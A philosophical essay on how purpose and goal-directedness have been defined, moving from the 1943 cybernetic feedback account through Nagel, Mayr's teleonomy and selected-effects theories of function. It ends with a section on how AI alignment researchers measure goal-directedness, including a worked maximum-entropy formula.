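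Suppose a torpedo points 10 degrees to the right of a ship. At each step its homing device measures the error and turns the torpedo back by K times that amount, where K is a fixed number. If the old error is *e*, the new one is *e* − K*e*, or (1 − K) times the old, so K determines how the error changes from step to step. In the table, a minus sign means that the torpedo points to the left of the ship.

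| K | Error in degrees at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | settles on the ship |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | corrects in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | swings for ever |
| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | swings more and more widely, and misses |
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 | turns steadily away (positive feedback) |

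The torpedo settles only if K lies between 0 and 2. Real devices have a further problem, because a signal takes time to go round the loop. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* lists a natural period among the features that all such closed paths share. Suppose K is 1, which would remove the error in one step if there were no delay, but the rudder responds to the error from one step earlier. Starting from two readings of 10 degrees, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each time the torpedo reaches the right heading, a late correction pushes it off again. Rosenblueth and colleagues mean something like this when they say that feedback with too little damping becomes positive at certain frequencies.

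Wiener and Bigelow had noticed such failures in machines. According to Nahas, they asked Rosenblueth whether patients ever overshoot in the same way when they try, for example, to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately thought of purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The 1943 paper describes a patient who shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills.

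From this likeness, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow "venture to suggest" that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. But their method compares behaviour, and if different structures can produce the same behaviour, a hand that moves like a badly damped machine does not establish that the brain contains the same kind of loop. Still, physiologists could test this hypothesis, which they could not do with the vitalists' life-force.

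The patient never gets his drink, and the torpedo with K = 2.2 never hits its ship, although it always corrects towards the ship. So a thing can have a goal in this sense and regularly miss it. Its goal is the state it corrects towards, which need not be the state it ends up in.

### What the authors say about final causes

Rosenblueth and colleagues treat causality, determinism and final causes as beyond the scope of their essay, and do not argue against final causes. They remark that people have often added the "vague concept" of a final cause to purpose, and that this set teleology against determinism. Purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and they recommend studying it while avoiding problems of causality. In their view, people who dismissed the idea of a cause that comes after its effect rejected the concept of purpose along with it.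 They also deny that teleology conflicts with determinism, since a torpedo could be fully deterministic and still steer by its own error.

It is odd to say that purpose has nothing to do with causes, because a homing device plainly causes the torpedo to turn. Nahas considers several readings of the claim. One possibility is that the authors want to replace one-way causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop. *The Engineering of Purpose* presents their view roughly this way, with the flush toilet as an example. The open valve lets in water, which lifts a float, which closes the valve. The valve in a sense closes itself, although every step is an ordinary cause with an ordinary effect. But their claim covers all purposeful behaviour, including the strike of the snake, which involves no such loop.

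Another reading is that they think talk of purpose only describes behaviour and does not explain it. Nahas prefers a third, on which causes belong to the study of a thing's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour. On this reading, anyone who worries about backward causation has confused the two. The paper's closing sentence supports him, since it connects causality with "functional" relationships and teleology with behaviour.

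On any of these readings, the question of final causes stays open. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" shows that one can describe a homing torpedo without mentioning final causes. Aquinas could accept this, since he expects to find an efficient cause at work wherever there is an end. Concluding that there are no final causes requires a further premise, such as that we should not believe in causes our descriptions can do without. The paper does not supply one.

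### Taylor's objections

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried an exchange about the 1943 definition. Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, wrote two criticisms, and two of the definition's three authors wrote one reply. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) points out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then an object that stays still while others move around it is behaving. He also notes that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which he takes to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation.

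On that understanding, nearly everything that comes to a stop has reached a goal. A clock that runs down stops with its hands at a definite hour, and it gets there on its own energy. So "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" cannot exclude the clock by saying that it has no final condition. The paper says instead that there is no final condition towards which the clock "strives", but defining purpose by striving is circular.

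In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor objects to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They keep the comparison between people and machines. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a human being.

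A critic can agree that the two cars behave alike, and that the man on the road has the same reason to jump out of the way of either, but still say that the first car's behaviour is purposeful only because of what the driver intends. The other car would then either have no purpose or derive its purpose from whoever sent it after the man.

The reply widened the definition on one point. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener now allowed that passive behaviour can be purposeful, and gave as examples the movements of a compass and of a weighted roulette wheel. A compass needle settles towards the north from wherever one turns it, but it is not very different from a stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill. Including it makes it harder to answer the complaint that the definition lets in too much.

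In his rejoinder, Taylor grants that the reply has removed some of the difficulties. He also accepts the criticism that he had not said what he means by purpose, and now explains it in terms of desires and beliefs. He uses "belief" broadly, so that a man who sits down on a chair believes it will hold him even if he never thinks about it. He doubts that anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

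### Goals that do not exist

Taylor's other main objection is that people pursue things that do not exist. A diver might spend years looking for a treasure ship that nobody ever built. He cannot reach any correlation with the ship, and no signals from it can guide him. His search is clearly purposeful, yet the 1943 definition appears to exclude it.

The difficulty comes from the logic of words like "seek". If a torpedo hits a ship, there has to be a ship that it hits. But *Intentional Inexistence* takes up the philosopher Franz Brentano's observation that attitudes such as seeking, hoping and desiring can have objects that do not exist. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man whether or not there was one. Brentano thought that merely physical things show nothing like this. Aquinas avoids the problem for human beings because he thinks the end, as the understanding presents it, moves the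 will, and someone can understand what a treasure ship would be even if there isn't one.

A defender of feedback can make some progress here by considering a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a house that has never been warmer than 15. It receives no signal from a warm house, but it compares the present temperature with a setting, and the setting exists. Perhaps the diver likewise compares what he finds with a description he has in mind, and would stop if he found a match. This seems to be the right repair, but it moves the goal from an object in the surroundings to something inside the system. An observer can still discover the thermostat's setting from outside, by warming the house until the heating stops.

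That test fails for someone who is trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses. Mathematicians have proved that no such construction exists, so nobody can give her one and see whether she stops. She would stop if she *thought* she had found one, but then we are explaining her goal by her beliefs, as Taylor wanted.

### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Others tried to define more exactly which systems have goals, without referring to minds. Okasha (2022) writes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) sought a single account that would cover people, organisms that cannot have intentions, and machines. Ernest Nagel defended an account of this kind in 1977. He denied that having a goal always involves something like a desire, because he thought a tadpole's development into a frog was clearly goal-directed but could find nothing in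 the tadpole that resembles a desire to be a frog.

For Nagel, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, and this shows in two features of its behaviour. The system is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates both with the blood of mammals, which is about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the proportion is close to 90 per cent again. Nagel's account improves on the "final condition" of 1943 because it covers systems like this one, which keep maintaining a goal instead of reaching it and stopping.

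Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl has both features too. It rolls to the bottom from any side and comes back if nudged. It can even follow the same arithmetic as the torpedo. If the bowl is round and full of honey, the marble near the bottom moves back at a speed proportional to its distance from the lowest point, so it loses the same fraction of that distance in every equal stretch of time. If the fraction is one half, the distances run 10, 5 and 2.5 millimetres, like the torpedo's errors with K = 0.5. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* notes a similar resemblance between the search for stability results in classical mechanics and arguments about persistence in biology. Nagel admitted that if such cases counted, almost every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

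Following Sommerhoff, he therefore added that the variables that control the system must be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, each must be able to take any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others. In the torpedo, for example, no law of physics prevents the rudder from being hard over when the heading is right, or straight when the heading is wrong. The two go together only because an engineer connected them. But in a given bowl, the marble's distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back, so those two variables are not independent.

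### Whether the marble fails the test

Bedau tests six versions of this condition and doubts that any of them separates the marble from the blood. If it is enough that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and the temperature of the rubber vary separately. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob hung above a magnet passes. If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds to the blood and not to the other. If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, the marble is excluded, but so is every working regulator, because a regulator works by matching its response to the disturbance.

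Nagel's answer to this last difficulty was to disregard any match that the system itself brings about. His example is James Watt's 1788 governor for the steam engine, in which two spinning weights move apart as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. Once someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the weights. Bedau replies that a bowl is no different, because if we slice off its sides, nothing brings the marble back. He adds that requiring a complicated causal connection does not help, since a pendulum whose length depended on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge would still be only a pendulum.

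The reply about the bowl is a little hasty, because the governor slows the engine by changing the supply of steam, whereas the marble returns using the energy the nudge gave it. Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour would therefore exclude the marble, along with the compass that two of them later counted as purposeful. But their version also excludes a soaring bird returning to its nest. A better condition might be that a goal-directed system controls some supply of energy other than the disturbance, whether inside or outside the system. This includes the bird and the governor but excludes the marble.

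The definition still covers systems that few people would say have a goal, such as the Earth. When volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air and warm the planet, rocks weather faster, which removes the gas over hundreds of thousands of years and cools the planet again. This process in effect controls how much of the sun's heat the Earth keeps, and that heat does not come from the volcanoes.

Bedau thinks the marble's behavior isn't goal-directed because it has no value for anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The mechanics are the same, but the marble's return to the bottom now helps the animal stay upright, so it is natural to say that the organ is for something. The beneficiary must have interests of its own, as a plant does but a whirlpool does not. This brings Bedau close to Aquinas's view that every end is a good, and he accepts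 that it may mean giving up a purely descriptive account of goals.

Value explains why the organ seems different from the bare marble, but it does not seem necessary for having a goal. A torpedo left over from a war might home on an empty hulk and benefit nobody, and we would still say that the hulk was its target. Bedau could answer that people built the torpedo for somebody's benefit. But then whether it has a goal depends on its history, not on what it is doing now.

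All these tests assume we already know which things have goals. Okasha points out that Nagel treated such judgements as data, and asks whether goals are objective features of nature or something people project onto it. If people project them, "may be interpreted" was the most accurate phrase in the 1943 definition. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms surely have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that taking an interest in a marble does not give it a goal.

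### What feedback does not settle

Even where feedback clearly identifies a goal, that goal may not be what the behaviour is good for. Freshwater plankton, for example, change their depth over a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as one can show with artificial lights, but that the behaviour's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he agrees that the goal and the function can differ.

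Faulty devices cause a related difficulty. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but holds the room at 25, then 25 is its goal by the test of persistence and plasticity. Bedau makes this point about defective systems in general. We can use feedback to detect that a torpedo has missed its target, but to judge that a device has the wrong target, we need to know what it ought to be doing. For the thermostat, that depends on the people who made it and use it.

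Feedback also leaves it unclear where the torpedo's goal comes from. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) hold that goal-directed behaviour comes from spatial fields outside the things they direct. For a torpedo that homes on sound, the field would presumably be the ship's noise spreading through the water. That fits the torpedo's behaviour well, but a goal in the older sense must belong to something, and critics of cybernetics such as Hans Jonas denied that a servomechanism could have a goal of its own.

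Feedback could explain how the warbler stays on course, since a bird that drifts in the wind can correct for it, but it is harder to see how feedback explains why the bird left when it did. No signal from the south had reached the bird, and it was not correcting an error in its position, because it had spent the whole summer in the same place. Something in the bird must already have connected short days and cold air with a flight south, and Mayr thought it was an inherited program.

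## Teleonomy: purpose as the running of an evolved program

Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist known for his work on the daily rhythms of animals, proposed the word "teleonomic" in a 1958 essay on adaptation, shortly before Mayr used it. Some of his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them, because they thought the second wording would make the end an efficient cause. Pittendrigh disagreed, since one can describe behaviour as directed to an end without claiming that the end produces it. He wanted a word that would not commit biologists to "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011, *Teleonomy*).

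Hennig points out that Aristotle had no such principle, because he kept final and efficient causes apart. He also found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used the word earlier. In 1937 Allport proposed "teleonomic" descriptions of people, which would state what a person seems to be trying to do without supposing that an inner trait makes her do it. Both men wanted, with good reason, to separate describing from explaining, since someone has to notice that turtles come ashore to lay eggs before anyone can ask why.

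Under Mayr's mature definition, included in Junger's extracts, a process is teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". This builds an explanation into the meaning of the word. Hennig objects that nobody could then discover that a teleonomic process has no program, only that the process was never teleonomic. The objection is fair, but it matters little because we can still use "goal-directed" for what we observe and treat the program as a hypothesis about what produces it.

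### Why the warbler left

In 1961 Mayr gave four causes for his warbler's departure: the shortening days, the cold air, the lack of insects in winter, and a genetic constitution that makes the bird respond to the season. The screech owl nesting beside it lacks this constitution and stays all winter. Mayr called the day length and the cold air *proximate* causes, because they act on the individual bird. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic constitution *ultimate* causes, which have acted through thousands of generations of natural selection.

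Mayr thinks biologists have often argued over causes when one had a proximate cause in mind and the other an ultimate one. He quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who contrasted an older explanation of why tadpoles grow legs, as an adaptation to life on land, with the discovery that even the youngest tadpoles grow them when fed thyroid gland. But the thyroid is the proximate cause, which triggers the growth in a particular tadpole, and the adaptation is the ultimate cause, which explains why tadpoles can respond to thyroid by growing legs.

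The program is hard to classify as either a proximate or an ultimate cause. Mayr again placed it among the ultimate causes in an interview, but it was also in the warbler on 25 August, and the owl shows that the cold air would not have triggered the flight without it. *The Teleological Program* (Vitale, 2021) quotes a 1992 passage in which Mayr says that teleonomy deals strictly with proximate causes. The sensible reading is that the running of the program is a proximate cause of the flight, and that ultimate causes explain where the program came from.

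### What counts as a program

A stone dropped into a well comes to rest at the bottom, and red-hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. Mayr calls such processes *teleomatic*, because they reach their end states by physical law alone. A teleonomic process also has an endpoint, such as a finished organ, a new location or an act of mating, but a program guides it there. In 1961 Mayr applied "teleonomic" to systems, and later only to processes and behaviour. Okasha thinks he was right to narrow the term, since we can ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what goal the antlers have.

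Requiring a program seems to rule out the marble in the bowl, which gave Nagel so much trouble, because a marble has no program. Whether it does depends on what a program is. In 1974 Mayr defined one as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a given end. Hulswit (1996) replies in *Teleology* that the words about information are unclear, and that without them the definition also covers the law of gravity.

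The words he leaves out matter. The warbler and the owl obey the same laws of physics in the same cold air, and only the warbler leaves, so the laws cannot explain the difference. But a stone and a feather also fall differently under the same laws, so a difference between the birds is not enough to show that a program is at work. Mayr needs the idea of a code. The machinery of a cell reads the sequence of units in its DNA, and different machinery could build something else from the same sequence, whereas nothing reads the shape of a feather as it falls.

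Mayr extended his definition beyond coded information. He meant it to cover artefacts, and in 1961 he had already called a programmed computer an "individual" that can act purposefully. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006) summarises the 1974 paper as saying that programmed behaviour occurs only in organisms and man-made machines. A computer has a code in the strict sense, but Mayr also included clocks, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded, and he gave the weight in a loaded die as perhaps the simplest program.

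A loaded die contains nothing coded. Gravity makes it fall as it does, and a die with an accidental lump of lead in the same place would fall the same way. If only the loaded die has a program, that must be because somebody placed the weight for a purpose. The word "prearranged" therefore covers many things that "coded" would exclude, and it does so by relying on somebody's purpose.

Nagel thought the definition was too broad even for organisms. He said the knee reflex is programmed but intuitively has no goal. His example is less clear than it looks, because the reflex helps keep a standing person's knee from buckling, although it does nothing useful when a doctor's hammer triggers it.

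### Closed and open programs

A program need not fix everything in advance. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow. As soon as it is independent, it seeks out other cowbirds, although it has never seen one. A gosling follows the first moving thing it meets after hatching and treats it as its parent. Mayr concludes that the cowbird inherits something like a picture of its own species, while the gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire one. He later called the cowbird's type of program closed and the gosling's type open.

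A single species can use both inherited and learned information. In the 1950s the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught thousands of starlings as they migrated through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. The adults headed for their usual winter quarters in northern France and Britain. The young birds, on their first migration, kept to the direction they would have flown from the Netherlands, and many ended up in southern France and Spain. Starlings seem to inherit the direction of their migration but have to learn where their winter quarters are.

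Nagel found the notion of an open program obscure. It also creates a problem, because if anything an animal learns can count as part of its program, the claim that it behaved a certain way because of its program is hard to disprove. Mayr answers that the program limits what an animal can learn and when. This can be tested, since a gosling that could form the same attachment at any age would count against it.

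Mayr uses a separate term, "purposive", for behaviour that involves planning, such as a pride of lions splitting into two groups to surround its prey. According to Okasha, he reserves the term for animals that have a mental representation of their goal. So Mayr does not think that having a goal requires cognition. A growing tadpole has a goal even though, unlike a lion, it has no mental representation of it.

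### Program against feedback

Mayr credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with seeing that purposeful behaviour is active and directed to a goal, but he thinks they emphasised the wrong feature. In the passages Junger reproduces, he argues that the person who sets a thermostat determines the house's temperature, and the naval officer who fires a torpedo determines its target. In his view, feedback only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise, and the real characteristic of goal-seeking is that something starts it.

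The program account fits the warbler, which had no error to correct before it left. The thermostat and the torpedo are odd examples for Mayr to choose, though, because the goal of each comes from what a person wanted. If the warbler were like the thermostat, somebody would have set its program. Mayr denies that anybody did, and says that an individual's behaviour is purposive but natural selection "is definitely not".

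Mayr could answer that the person's wish explains how the thermostat got its setting, just as selection explains how the warbler got its program, and that in both cases what now controls the behaviour is internal. That seems right, but it also brings him closer to the cyberneticians than he admits, because a feedback device needs such a setting too. Mayr himself says that a program must allow for disturbances, and that a developing embryo has innumerable feedback devices to keep it on course. Similarly, a program that only started the warbler's flight could not correct for a crosswind.

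Vitale adds that Mayr owed the cyberneticians more than these remarks suggest. Mayr took the idea of a program from the field that grew out of the 1943 paper, though the paper itself does not contain it. He also extended the idea of goal-directed behaviour from whole animals to the growth of embryos. Vitale thinks this extension risks attributing intentions to embryos, because the 1943 definition started from voluntary human action.

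### "In order to" and "and thereby"

Mayr argued in 1974 that paraphrasing a purposive statement in neutral terms loses part of its meaning. His example was that the wood thrush migrates in the autumn *in order to escape* the bad weather and food shortages of the north. He objected that saying it migrates *and thereby escapes* them leaves out why it migrates, whereas "in order to" implies that a program governs the flight.

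The two versions differ. A thrush blown south by a storm would thereby escape the winter, but it would not have gone south in order to escape. A migrating thrush also thereby burns fat and carries ticks to new places, but it does not fly in order to do either. So "in order to" means that the escape was no accident and that the escape, rather than some other effect, is what the flight is for.

A program explains why the flight was no accident, but it is less clear that it can identify escape, rather than some other effect, as the flight's purpose. Mayr says that the program "foresees" its endpoint, but the case of the young starlings suggests that an inherited program may contain little more than a direction and a set of conditions for leaving. Nothing in it has to correspond to winter or hunger. To learn that the flight is for escaping them, we have to ask why thrushes have the program.

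### How the end drops out

Mayr's explanation of the warbler's flight therefore needs two steps.

1. The warbler flew because its program responded to short days and cold air. All of these existed before the flight or during it.
2. The warbler has this program because it inherited it from birds that flew south and survived, while birds without it tended to die in the northern winter. All of this happened before the warbler hatched.

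Neither step involves anything that happens after the warbler leaves. Its ancestors' escapes, not its own, help explain its flight. If it dies in a storm over the sea, the explanation of why it set out stays the same. No future event caused the flight, and nobody had the escape in mind.

Philosophers have developed the second step into a general account of functions. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if Z is a consequence of the thing's being there and the thing is there because it does Z. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is its function.

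Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula in which gas leaks from a hose in a laboratory and knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and releasing gas is a consequence of the leak, so by Wright's formula releasing gas is the leak's function. Ruth Millikan avoided such cases in 1984 by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has the function Z if it descends by copying from earlier things that did Z, and it exists partly because they did Z. Hearts meet this condition, but the leak doesn't, because it isn't a copy of anything. On this view, called the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected in the past.

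The account explains how something can have a purpose it usually fails to achieve. Almost no sperm cells fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their purpose, because sperm exist today as a result of the few earlier ones that did.

This account is less precise about which effect counts as the function. Flying south took the warbler's ancestors out of the cold and towards food, and so kept them alive to breed. Okasha notes that choosing one of these successive effects as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

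The selected-effects account also undermines Mayr's claim that evolutionary biologists ask "how come?" and not "what for?". If warblers have their program because it took earlier warblers away from the winter, then the answer to "how come?" includes what the program is for. The explanation still refers to escaping the winter, though not as a future event or a thought in someone's mind. An Aristotelian might say that this is all he ever meant. But on the selected-effects account, escaping explains the program only because particular birds did escape, whereas Aquinas thinks that an agent could have an end that nothing of its kind had ever reached.

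### Whether "program" assumes what it should explain

People write computer programs to get something done, so calling DNA a program may seem to assume a purpose already. Mayr's wording reinforces this impression, because he explains goal-directedness by a program and then defines a program as information that leads a process towards "a given end". Hennig remarks that this definition tells us little about programs that we did not already know, though he thinks Mayr may have been wise to stay vague.

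A defender of teleonomy can avoid the circle by removing the end from the definition of a program. A program would then be a coded set of conditional instructions, such as "when the days are short and the air turns cold, fly south", and selection would explain how the instructions came to be useful. But under this definition the program does not supply the purpose by itself, because a random string of code could be a program too, and running it would not be for anything.

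The biological objection is more serious. Okasha calls the program view "at best a metaphor". Modern geneticists describe the genome as reacting to its surroundings, and which genes a cell uses often depends on outside triggers. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same animal have nearly the same DNA but use different parts of it. The genes and the rest of the cell control each other equally, so it seems arbitrary to call the genes the program and everything else the conditions under which it runs.

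Mayr could reply that responding to triggers is what conditional instructions do. This works well for the warbler, which waits for short days before migrating. Okasha thinks the reply fails in general, because Mayr requires the program to *start* the process, and in development an outside trigger often starts it. One could drop that requirement and claim only that inherited differences in DNA help to explain why warblers migrate and owls do not. Few biologists would deny this, but on this weaker account nothing in the bird corresponds to a plan of the journey, let alone a plan of the whole bird.

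None of this undermines the second step. Natural selection requires inherited differences that affect survival, whether or not the inherited material resembles a computer program. Someone who rejects the program as an account of how organisms work can still say that warblers migrate because migrating helped their ancestors survive.

### Form, program and final cause

Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" to get away from Aristotle, but Vitale reports that Mayr thought the concept consistent with Aristotle, once we set aside later vitalist and cosmic interpretations of him. Mayr and the biologist Max Delbrück both compared Aristotle's "form" to a genetic program. The comparison partly holds, because an oak's form, like its DNA, is already in the parent tree, passes to the acorn, and directs the acorn's growth before the new oak exists. But for Aristotle the form is the organisation of the whole living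 oak, which is lost when the tree dies. DNA is one of the oak's materials, and a tree that has just died still has it.

Hulswit thinks this difference counts against Mayr. Mayr argued that a program raises no problem about causes because it is material and exists before the process it controls. Hulswit replies that a program needs a material carrier but is not the same as its carrier, since different materials can carry the same information. In Aristotle's terms, the information is form, not matter.

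Hulswit then draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who held that final causes are general types and never particular events. Someone who wants an apple pie, for example, would be satisfied with any pie of that kind. For Peirce, final causation brings about a general kind of result without fixing how it comes about, so if something blocks one route, the process may take another. He also held that final causes need efficient causes to work, and compared them to a court and its sheriff, since the court can do nothing unless the sheriff acts. On this view, a program that brings a bird south by different routes in different weather is a good example of a final cause.

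Hulswit is right that Mayr's argument against final causes applies only to causes that lie in the future. Neither Peirce nor Aquinas believed in such causes. Hulswit's positive claim is harder to accept. He asks how a program could lead to the same general result from different starting points if it were only an efficient cause. A fairly simple answer is that a torpedo can reach a ship from different starting points because different errors produce different corrections, each of which is an ordinary physical event. A follower of Peirce may insist that we cannot explain what all these events have in common without mentioning the ship. That is true, but it repeats Geach's point about tendencies and leaves open whether what the events have in common is a further cause.

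Peirce's theory also treats some inanimate processes as teleological, which Mayr would not accept. Peirce thought that a gas spreading through a room is weakly teleological because it tends towards an end state, whatever the separate molecules do. Hulswit accepts that every natural process is teleological to some degree, and he rejects Mayr's distinction between teleonomic and teleomatic processes altogether. On this view, cooling iron has an end in a weak sense, so we again cannot distinguish a goal from a mere endpoint.

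Hulswit and Mayr disagree about evolution for the same reason. The biologist Francisco Ayala had suggested that evolution is directed towards genetic codes that improve reproduction. Mayr thought this far too general to be a goal, and said one might as well call extinction the goal, since 99.9 per cent of evolutionary lines have ended in it. Hulswit reasonably replies that a final cause should explain how those lines arose, and extinction does not. Better reproduction does explain it, but only through the survival of particular organisms, which Mayr can accept without giving evolution a goal.

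### A creature without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. Suppose it produced a copy of the warbler instead. The copy would fly, eat insects and leave when the days grew short. But it would have no ancestors, and none of its parts would exist because of what earlier wings or hearts did. So according to the selected effects account, its wings would not be for flying and its heart would not be for pumping.

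Many people find this absurd. Millikan accepts it, and replies that a theory of function should explain the functions of actual organisms, not match our reactions to impossible ones. The reply has some force, because our confidence that the copy's heart is for pumping probably comes from its resemblance to hearts that have a history. The first bird with a mutation that sent it south is a more ordinary case, and harder to dismiss. The flight saved the bird's life, but on this account the mutation did not yet have the function of escaping the winter. It gained that function in the bird's descendants.

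But under Mayr's own definition, the swamp warbler's migration would be teleonomic, because the bird has the same DNA as a real warbler. The philosopher David Hull had called the definition historical, and Mayr rejected the label. In Junger's extracts, Mayr says it is "quite immaterial" to whether a process is teleonomic if its program came from gradual selection, a lucky large mutation or individual learning. He also says that each program is the result of natural selection, but he seems to mean this as a fact about organisms, not as part of the definition.

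The two accounts can both be right if goals and functions are different things, as Okasha argues. The copy's flight would then have a goal but no function. That goal would have to come from the copy's program alone, and the program may contain only a direction. If so, the copy would not be flying south to escape the winter, as the real warbler is.

### The renewed debate over teleonomy

Biologists used "teleonomy" widely in the 1960s and 1970s and then largely lost interest, partly because they could not agree on its meaning. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod used it for the project all living things share of preserving and multiplying their kind. The biologist Peter Corning, among those who have recently revived the term, argues that organisms' goal-directed behaviour is a cause of natural selection as well as a result of it. This is true, but Mayr had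 no reason to deny it. When some warblers migrate and others stay, their behaviour helps determine which of them survive.

Biologists need the word "teleonomy" less than they did in 1958. Pittendrigh wanted them to be able to mention ends without seeming to endorse a disreputable kind of explanation. Since Wright and Millikan, they can say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs, and mean it as an explanation, without implying that a later event causes an earlier one. They still lack an agreed way to tell which processes have goals.

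Okasha doubts that observing behaviour will ever provide one, because the same behaviour is compatible with too many goals. He thinks goal-directed processes either share something inside the system, as Mayr supposed, or have nothing important in common, and we group them because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. Psychologists have found that people see purposes too readily from an early age, so the second is a real possibility. A growing tadpole, a healing wound and a homing salmon work in very different ways, and understanding one does little to help us understand the others.

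If there is a common feature, Okasha's best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. The state need not be conscious. A system might compare the represented goal with the present state and act to reduce the difference. A salmon could represent its home stream even after the stream had dried up. This account improves on Mayr's idea of a program by explaining why deliberate human action belongs in the same class.

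Okasha's suggestion may also exclude much of what Mayr wanted to include. The tadpole qualifies only if its genes represent a frog, which is controversial. Okasha describes a hunting spider, *Portia*, that takes long detours to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey. Experiments indicate that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, which happens to lead it along the most direct path, although it appears to plan its route. Mayr could call the detour teleonomic, since the spider presumably inherits the rule. On Okasha's suggestion, the answer would depend on whether anything in the spider represents catching the prey, and nothing in the rule about lines does.

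## How alignment researchers define and measure goal-directedness

Okasha doubts whether anything in the hunting spider represents catching its prey, and the same doubt applies to trained AI systems. Alignment researchers, who try to make such systems do what their designers intend, have a practical reason to resolve it, because developers can test a system in only a limited number of situations before people start using it. If the system has a goal and we know what it is, we can predict roughly what it will do in untested situations. For example, a chess program that plays to win will probably take an undefended queen, even in a position that never came up in testing.

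Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call beliefs, intentions and goals the most natural concepts for predicting what an agent will do, including when thorough safety testing is not feasible. Knowing what a system is capable of is not enough to predict what it will do, since the same drone could deliver either a pizza or a bomb (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Researchers can measure an AI agent's "time horizon", roughly the length of the tasks it can complete, without defining "goal".

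Researchers have proposed definitions of goal-directedness that rely on different kinds of evidence. Some depend only on how a system behaves, some on how it would behave if its actions had different effects, and some on what happens inside it.

### Goals that predict behaviour

The behavioural definitions come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals whenever this helps us predict what it does. He called this taking the "intentional stance". The 1943 definition of purpose also depends on how behaviour "may be interpreted", but Dennett's standard is stricter because the interpretation must help us predict the behaviour.

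*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness.

1. Choose which of the system's actions to count as decisions, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes more preferred.
2. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of model policies, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing about the system except how well it does.
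3. Find the model policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *m* is one of the model policies, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it observes, and *n* is the number of actions available to it. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when it follows π. For a single decision, the model policies give each action a probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably.

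Suppose an agent can press one of four buttons. One opens a door and the others do nothing. The utility function gives 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent presses the useful button with probability *p*, the best model also presses it with probability *p* and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three. The score, measured in nats, is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/3) + ln 4.

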